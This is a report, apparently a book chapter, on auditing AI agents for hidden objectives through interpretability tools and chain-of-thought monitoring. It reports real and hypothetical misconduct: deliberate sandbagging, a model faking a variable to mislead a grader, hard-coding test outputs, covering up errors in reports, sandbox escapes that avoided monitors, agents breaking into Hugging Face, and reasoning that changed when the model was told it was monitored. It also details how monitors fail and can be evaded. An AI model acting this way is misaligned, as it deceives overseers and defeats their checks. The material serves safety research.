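Three of the four teams found the right answer, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

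The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and read the training passages where those features were strongest. Anthropic later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence and found the relevant documents just as well, without using the model's internals.

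The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an odd action, such as a model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search for text similar to that recipe finds only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model biases, and the researchers turned these on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The game shows that internals can explain a strange action, but the teams' success depended mostly on the training data. Anthropic concluded that the work did not establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers said that every technique may have benefited from training documents that openly discussed AI models with this objective. If an agent became score-seeking only because its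 training rewarded high scores, there would be no such documents to find.

### Repeating the audit without the documents

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used the same documents but rewarded the biases in a simpler way, then trained the model to withstand an automated interrogator.

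Making the original model write the user's next message revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of attempts, and making it complete a sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. On the replica, both rates were nearly zero.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, in actions as different as adding pointless decimals, recommending a film and urging people to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to text about chemistry and technology, so an auditor might not have understood what it meant. They did not run an auditing game with the replica, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

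In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate the model from the original game. The auditor could identify the hidden objective without access to training data, by conversing with the model and using an NLA, which describes the model's activations in text. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and read in the NLA's descriptions that this was a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help the auditor.

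This result is an improvement on 2025, when the team without training data failed. But the NLA worked only because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA they trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The model had also learned about its objective from written descriptions, so it had learned words for what it was doing. An agent that learned the same objective through trial and error might not have.

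### AuditBench

One hidden objective is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in certain conversations. For example, some of the models are biased towards Russia's interests when discussing policy.

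The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Each condition consisted of 896 audits, 16 for each of the 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
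| A helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the openings of many replies for the target to continue | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

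None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. The helper seems to explain their success, because the same techniques were useless without it. In two-thirds of runs where the auditor had to write its own text for the target to continue, it never tried the technique. The helper produced a wide variety of prompts automatically, so the auditor only had to read the results.

The auditor often failed to interpret the evidence from internal tools. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test outputs. The sparse autoencoder showed features for programming-contest formats, which were a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it made them report faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

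Some models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation were among the exceptions. Chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and an activation oracle in 14, but two of the helper-based tools revealed it in 15.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the results as much as the tool did. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then taught the models to keep quiet about it by showing them discreet answers, and for some they also penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and discreet answers, and 22.2% with models trained on conversations and penalties. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour confesses more readily and tends to reproduce those descriptions when it continues raw text. Internal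 tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the hardest.

These figures probably understate what is possible now, because auditing models have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that better agents may need less help to use their tools. The benchmark can't be used to measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that has none, because every model in AuditBench had something to find and every audit ended in ten guesses.

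### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

Researchers plant objectives in models so that they can check an audit's findings against a known answer. This kind of test is useful only if planted objectives resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a quirk is trained into a model affects how easily tools that inspect the model's internals can find it. They trained 61 small models with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily the tools found the quirk would then come mainly from the training.

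The differences were large, and the methods' ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. But quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in a further 96 models that had learned their quirk by imitating another model's answers.

Real objectives arise during normal training, so these results suggest that audits of planted objectives overstate how well internal tools work. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for submarines is much narrower than an objective that shapes everything an agent does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with naturally occurring ones.

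Tools that don't look inside the model have a similar weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted race and gender biases and found that an auditor without internal tools did much better on models that voiced their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Auditors can't count on an agent with something to hide to voice it as often.

### What developers have found before release

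Anthropic already uses these methods on models it is about to release, in which nobody has planted anything. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, compares the model's internals with those of another model. It also covers tests in which Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user's first language as Russian early on. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

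A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is more like the purchasing agent's missing rotor. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model gave no reason in its written output, but in the NLA's descriptions the variable was a way to mislead a grader.

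Anthropic has also examined a model's internals to find out whether it understood what it was doing. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Similar evidence could help the purchasing company, since the agent's activations might show whether it was aware of the wrong rotor when it wrote its note.

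### From a representation to an objective

Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model is pursuing it. A security guard thinks about theft without wanting to steal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on their maze-running model and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map showing the model's position and the goal square. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. But an auditor can't tell from a location's presence on the map whether the model is trying to reach it. The same would be true of a useless key that appeared on the map.

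In another test of Opus 4.6, a hurried auditor might have wrongly concluded that the model had planned to deceive its user. Anthropic's testers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the NLA's descriptions contained references to deception. Those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out the answer in advance, relied on that, and merely registered the conflict. A separate method that traces how features influence one another supported the conclusion that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

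Steering provides stronger evidence because it changes the representation without changing the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 much the same odd-number puzzle that o3 had trouble with, with a reward for even numbers in the prompt. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the reward information, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation at that one token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

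This is good evidence that the model's belief about the reward affected its choice, but weaker evidence of a general objective. Its choice of even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A company worried about loyalty would need to see the same influence in many kinds of task.

The most detailed work on goals inside a language model is *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026). They gave a coding model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for a representation of the next job before the model began it. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They could turn this representation into a correct description of the job more than 90% of the time, three tokens before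 the model started on it. When they transplanted the representation from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same job up to 96% of the time. In both tests, a judge model counted partial matches as successes.

So a language model can have an internal state that comes before an action, guides it and adapts to new circumstances, which is most of what people mean by a goal. But the prompt had listed these jobs, so they were parts of an assigned objective. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the prompt and compares the task with the progress so far to work out what is left to do, rather than carrying the goal from token to token. If that is right, an objective that no prompt contains, such as score-seeking, may lie in how the model reads its instructions, and an auditor looking for a stored goal would not find one.

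The experiment also shows how hard it is to prove that a particular representation is *the* goal. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model still did most of its jobs. Its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250 heads. Other parts of the model could evidently do the same work, so a developer who finds and removes one representation of a bad objective may leave the objective in place.

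### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent scans its internals and finds no sign of score-seeking. A clean result is more reassuring the less often such a scan misses score-seeking. Assume the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of score-seeking before the scan, and that the scan never flags a loyal agent. If it detects score-seeking as often as AuditBench's auditors succeeded with the easiest models, a clean result lowers the odds to 3 × (1 − 0.513), or about 1.5 to 1. At the success rate for the hardest models, the odds fall only to about 2.3 to 1. To lower the odds to 1 to 20, the scan would have to catch more than 98% of score-seeking agents.

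In reality, the developer doesn't know the rate for its own agent, because nobody has a collection of models with known, naturally acquired objectives on which to measure it. Repeating the scan helps only if the misses are due to chance, and AuditBench suggests that many are not. Using chat alone, its auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17.

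The tools can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that current oracles provide no confidence estimates with their answers. For free-text answers, the best substitute it tested was to ask the oracle the same question twenty times and measure how often the answers agree. This catches wild guesses, but an oracle with a blind spot could give the same wrong answer every time.

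### Amodei and Nanda

Two well-known researchers disagreed about this in 2025, before most of the evidence existed. Amodei argued that developers need to look inside models because behaviour is an unreliable guide when a model may be deceptive. Asking a model whether it is deceptive, he wrote, is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He cited the auditing game as an early sign of progress.

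Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepted that behaviour is an unreliable guide but objected that people did not hold interpretability to the same standard. Its tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because a researcher who understands 99% of a model may have missed the part that matters. Nanda did not expect either approach to become highly reliable, which he tentatively defined as having a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommended combining several imperfect methods that are likely to fail in different ways.

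One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model wouldn't need to prove that something was absent from the rest, because they could discard the rest and run only the part they understood. Another replied that the best existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain.

Companies put much more effort into making a model's answers sound friendly than researchers do with their test models. This supports Amodei's side, because it means that in real products internals may be a more faithful guide than answers. That advantage would shrink if developers began training models to produce reassuring internal readings.

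Later evidence supports Nanda's view on reliability. AuditBench's best tools did not look inside the model, and in *The Model Organism Lottery* the success of internal tools depended heavily on how the target model was trained. Nanda's team has since given up trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argued for testing methods on practical tasks and noted that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on test awareness. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had come to favour probes because they are simple, boring and actually work.

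Amodei was right that a model's internals can reveal things its behaviour doesn't. The NLA identified a hidden objective without any training data, and it produced a plausible explanation for Mythos Preview's false variable, which the model's output did not explain. But with less than a month until 2027, neither result comes close to a scan that could certify a model as free of bad objectives.

For the purchasing company, a positive finding would be useful mainly as a lead. Suppose an NLA described the agent as trying to mislead its reviewer when it left the rotor out of its note. The agent's developer could fairly object that NLAs can produce false descriptions. That objection would be much weaker if steering the agent away from that representation made it mention the rotor, and if the agent also bought less carefully in unscored weeks. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that internal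 evidence alone would ever convince other people that a model was deceptive. In this example, the difference between purchases in scored and unscored weeks would be the evidence most likely to persuade an outsider.

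## What the chain of thought reveals about objectives

A chain of thought sometimes includes the reason for an action. It is also already in words, so reading it avoids the mistakes of detail that a natural language autoencoder often makes when it puts a model's activations into words. If the purchasing agent wrote that admitting to the wrong rotor would lower its score, the company would have evidence that the agent was trying to protect its score, which a year of payment records could not show.

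### Why models write out their plans

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token. To solve a problem that takes more steps than the layers allow, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory on hard tasks, and an agent whose misconduct takes careful planning will probably do some of that planning there.

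Guan, Wang and colleagues give a good example in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. They told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, then gave it a multiple-choice question on the subject. The model answered incorrectly, and its chain of thought included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Without the chain of thought, the wrong answer would have looked like ignorance.

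Simple misconduct may leave no such trace in the chain of thought. The purchasing agent could omit the rotor from one note without planning. But to keep the mistake out of the note, the returns form and its reply to the technician, it would have to track what each person knew, which it would be more likely to do in its written reasoning.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from any evidence it has, what an agent is doing and especially whether the agent is misbehaving. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs as well as reasoning in its definition of monitorability.

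A chain of thought can be faithful or useful to a monitor without being both. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful chain of thought in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Conversely, suppose the purchasing agent writes a paragraph of invented reasons in a recognisable style whenever it skips comparing suppliers. A monitor could use that style to catch every skipped comparison, even though none of the reasons would be true.

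Guan and colleagues argue that developers do not need faithfulness for most practical purposes, as long as the monitor's predictions are right. This is convincing for a rule about actions, but a rule about objectives demands more because it concerns why the agent acted. To check the loyalty rule, a monitor needs the chain of thought to reveal the agent's real reason, at least whenever that reason affected what the agent did, and this comes close to requiring faithfulness.

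### How OpenAI measured it

A test of monitorability needs cases in which the researchers already know the right answer. Guan and colleagues used three kinds.

| Type of test | How the researchers know the answer | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They add something to the prompt and measure how much the model's answers change | Whether a patient's own opinion influenced the diagnosis |
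| Process | They choose problems with only a few known solutions | Which theorem the model used |
| Outcome-property | They can check the result directly | Whether the model cheated on a coding task that nobody could complete honestly |

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it does not flag cases that lack it. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0.

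This score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones scores 0.98 whether half of all runs are bad or only one in a thousand. But if only one in a thousand is bad, about 91% of the monitor's alarms will be false.

Intervention tests have to score a monitor on the share of answers it attributes to the added text, because nobody can tell which individual answers the text influenced. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time after a hint that the answer is D. The hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it attributes at least 71% of those D answers to the hint, and about half marks if it attributes 35% of them.

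Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only the agent's tool calls and final answers, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally low when a monitor could read only actions or a short chain of thought. Guan and colleagues doubted that anyone could rely on monitoring in those conditions without much better monitors.

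Among the tests of misbehaviour, monitors did worst on tasks that were impossible because a tool or some information was missing. On these tasks, the model could misbehave by claiming to have finished, which takes no planning. The purchasing agent's note about the rotor is a similar case.

Giving the monitor more evidence did not always help. While monitoring its own training runs, OpenAI found a few cases in which text in the agent's final response, seemingly designed to fool the model that graded the agent, also fooled the monitor. A note that the purchasing agent wrote to impress its manager might mislead a monitor in the same way.

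The study used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's own agents. It suggested two ways to improve monitoring. A developer can often replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model has similar ability and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. The developer can also ask the agent questions after the task and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies. For example, it could ask the purchasing agent what went wrong with last week's order.

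### One run and every run

When OpenAI released some of these tests in April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that monitoring the chain of thought may also help reveal a model's goals and values. It is easier to see how monitoring reveals the reasons for a particular action.

Suppose the agent's reasoning about the rotor includes the sentence "mentioning this would hurt my rating". That is strong evidence of why the agent wrote this note as it did. But the agent might seek a high score in every task, only when its prompt mentions ratings, or only when it has already made a mistake. Any of these objectives would explain the sentence, and the company could distinguish between them only by observing the agent in other conditions.

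A monitor can catch a bad plan by reading the run that contains it. Verifying that an agent follows the loyalty rule means ruling out such plans in every run, including future ones, so it depends on how strongly the absence of incriminating text indicates that there is no bad plan.

Suppose a score-seeking agent mentions its score in 40% of runs, and a loyal agent never does. If the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of score-seeking, one silent run would lower them to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to 1. Ten silent runs would lower them to about 1 to 55 if the runs were independent. But if half of all score-seeking agents never mention their score, no number of silent runs can bring the odds below 1.5 to 1.

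Evidence from open models suggests that what a model leaves out of its chain of thought is not random. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and searched their text for words related to the hint. The results below cover the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
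|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with no mention of the hint anywhere was 2.4% when the hint was a professor's opinion, but about 17% when it was improperly obtained information. A monitor tested on professors' opinions would therefore seem more reliable than it was for improperly obtained information, which is closer to what an auditor cares about. Keyword searches are crude, since a model can paraphrase a hint or mention it without being influenced by it.

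Models can also cheat without writing about it. Every model attempted to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and some wrote almost no reasoning for the step that the monitor flagged, according to Help Net Security. In other cases, a model considered whether an action counted as cheating and then took it anyway. Reading the reasoning is more conclusive when investigators already know what the agent did and want to know why, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

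### The decline in 2026

In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and other organisations described the ability to monitor models' reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026). This ability could weaken if models learned to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, or learned to control what they write, and both happened in 2026.

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Measuring it can give early warning that a model might be able to mislead a monitor, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot do so to deceive. CoT-Control, a test built by OpenAI and several universities, pairs more than 13,000 ordinary problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters in the reasoning or avoiding a certain word.

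OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results in March 2026. The 13 models tested followed instructions to control their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, but continued. The models had much better control over what they showed to users. Lee, He and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low.

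OpenAI published the figures in the first row of this table in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. The other rows come from tests that AISI ran before the release.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about reasoning followed, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
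| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. The figures can be compared across the three models in the table, but not directly with the March results, which covered all lengths. The last row gives the estimated minutes a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

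A model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which instruction and which monitorability test were used. OpenAI therefore also measured monitorability directly.

In ordinary conditions, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, except in two tests. In those tests, added text changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to that text. For a rule about objectives, this kind of failure matters most, because a reader would come away with the wrong reason for the answer. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended Astra to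 write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, but this was not always a good sign. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning could change when the model was told it was being monitored. The researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When they didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they told Astra about this monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also read the actions still caught every attack, as expected when the action itself is incriminating.

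OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding task, and chose problems hard enough that it needed written reasoning. A monitor with the full record always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise long reasoning as something else, so the main danger is misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. This includes many things an auditor would want to catch, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer.

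AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, shows that the decline extends beyond one company's tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In May, Taylor had said, as a personal view, that existing methods could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things.

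According to 凤凰网, the December report puts Astra's ability without written reasoning at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for any model AISI had tested before it. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and the report doesn't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

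AISI found that monitoring an agent's actions was becoming harder too. It had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

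OpenAI expects reasoning to become still less informative as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at the company found that models can do more without written reasoning if they are better at predicting text or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently varies, because in the March study it reduced the controllability of a small open model more than tenfold.

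The trend continued in November. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying results for GPT-6 Astra came from tests that told the model to evade monitors, and that the model follows security and safety restrictions better than its predecessor. It also says that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

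### How training can teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. Guan and colleagues warn that training may put unintended pressure on the chain of thought. For example, a developer who means to penalize taking shortcuts might end up penalizing reasoning that mentions them.

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 points, an honest attempt succeeds half the time, and a shortcut always works. The developer wants to subtract 8 points for taking a shortcut, but the penalty applies to any reasoning that mentions one.

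| What the model does | Average reward with the intended penalty | Average reward with the misplaced penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 5 | 5 |
| Discusses and takes a shortcut | 2 | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 2 | 10 |

The penalty is intended to make honest attempts earn the most reward. If it applies only when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it earn the most instead. The model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, so some attempts don't mention the shortcut simply by chance. Training makes those attempts more common because they earn more, even if the model never plans to conceal anything.

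Someone who read only the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved. OpenAI has committed not to put direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its most capable reasoning models.

Guan and colleagues deliberately caused such damage to see whether their tests would detect it. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter and eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel", which the monitorability tests detected easily. The researchers penalised another model for mentioning three particular topics, including cheating on its reward. Only one of 13 tests showed a drop, and it was small. The researchers think this was because those topics rarely came up in training. A developer that relied on a few tests could still miss similarly narrow damage caused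 by accident.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the developer doesn't penalize the reasoning directly. A developer that rewards short reasoning to save money encourages the model to leave out anything it doesn't need for the answer. Training that affects how a model writes its final answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. The purchasing company would create a similar problem if it found the sentence about ratings and had the developer train the agent not to write such sentences. The company would lose its best evidence, and the agent might still seek high scores.

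### When reasoning is necessary but incomplete

One paper from October 2026 finds that a chain of thought can hide an influence even when the model could not have answered without it. But another from the same month shows that training can make chains of thought more informative.

Earlier researchers had proposed that chain of thought monitoring fails when a model could have reached its answer without a chain of thought, since the text may then be a justification it produced afterwards. They argued that if the model needs the chain of thought, it will be monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models. It counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one.

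On a hard medical-diagnosis task, researchers removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. Both influences were almost always missing from the reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues argue that a model may need to write to solve a problem without needing to write about everything that affects its solution. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Age might also slightly bias many steps without being the subject of any of them. They expect monitoring to work when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is looking for.

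To cover up a series of bad orders, the purchasing agent would probably have to reason at length about who knows what. A general preference for high scores might only affect what it chooses to put in each note. The monitor would therefore have a good chance of catching the cover-up but could easily miss the preference, which is what the loyalty rule forbids.

A model may leave a consideration out of its chain of thought because it is routine, not because the model is hiding a motive. A doctor who took a patient's sex into account might not mention it for the same reason. But an agent that had learned to seek high scores might also treat its score as routine and leave it out, so an auditor could miss that objective even if the agent wasn't trying to hide it.

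Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They propose an additional training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of a chain of thought and an output. They then compare an output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability across all the sampled chains. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39, before an adjustment for length. If the output is equally probable after every sampled chain of thought, the reward is 0.

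To avoid teaching the model to deceive, the method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for. It also limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried it on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks without revealing this in its reasoning.

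| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that genuinely work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Without the limit on private codes, it caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions.

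In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On a set of science questions, their method then recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

These results show that a developer can repair some of the damage training does. They do not fully answer Bürger and colleagues, because reasoning can predict an action very well without giving the real reason for it. A chain of thought that justifies a diagnosis with laboratory values makes the diagnosis easy to predict, even if the patient's sex was the deciding factor. Anwar and colleagues report that their training made models' answers depend more on the reasoning, which should help. But their method mainly rewards text that shows what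 the agent will do, so it is better suited to rules about actions than to the loyalty rule.

### What outside auditors can read

Most of this research depends on reading the raw chain of thought, which the large developers generally do not give to customers. Guan and colleagues excluded Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models from their comparison because those developers shared only summaries. An auditor who cannot see the reasoning misses even more. In Young's data, an auditor reading only the final answers would have missed the hint in 67% of the cases where a model followed it. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

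OpenAI now monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, including use by customers, and its monitors can read the full reasoning. The purchasing company would therefore depend on OpenAI to notice any reasoning about the agent's score, unless the company switched to a downloadable model and did all the monitoring itself.

Summaries can also be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. AISI warned that this could undermine its plans to monitor such tests by reading summaries. If the purchasing agent's record had no summary for the step where it wrote its note, the company could not tell whether the agent had written no reasoning or the developer's service had failed to supply a summary.

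## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the asymmetry

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Outside auditors seldom see a model's raw chain of thought, but three researchers who investigated the intrusion could read it alongside the actions of more than a thousand agents. Their investigation is therefore a good test of whether actions are still easier to establish than objectives when an auditor has evidence of both.

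### What happened

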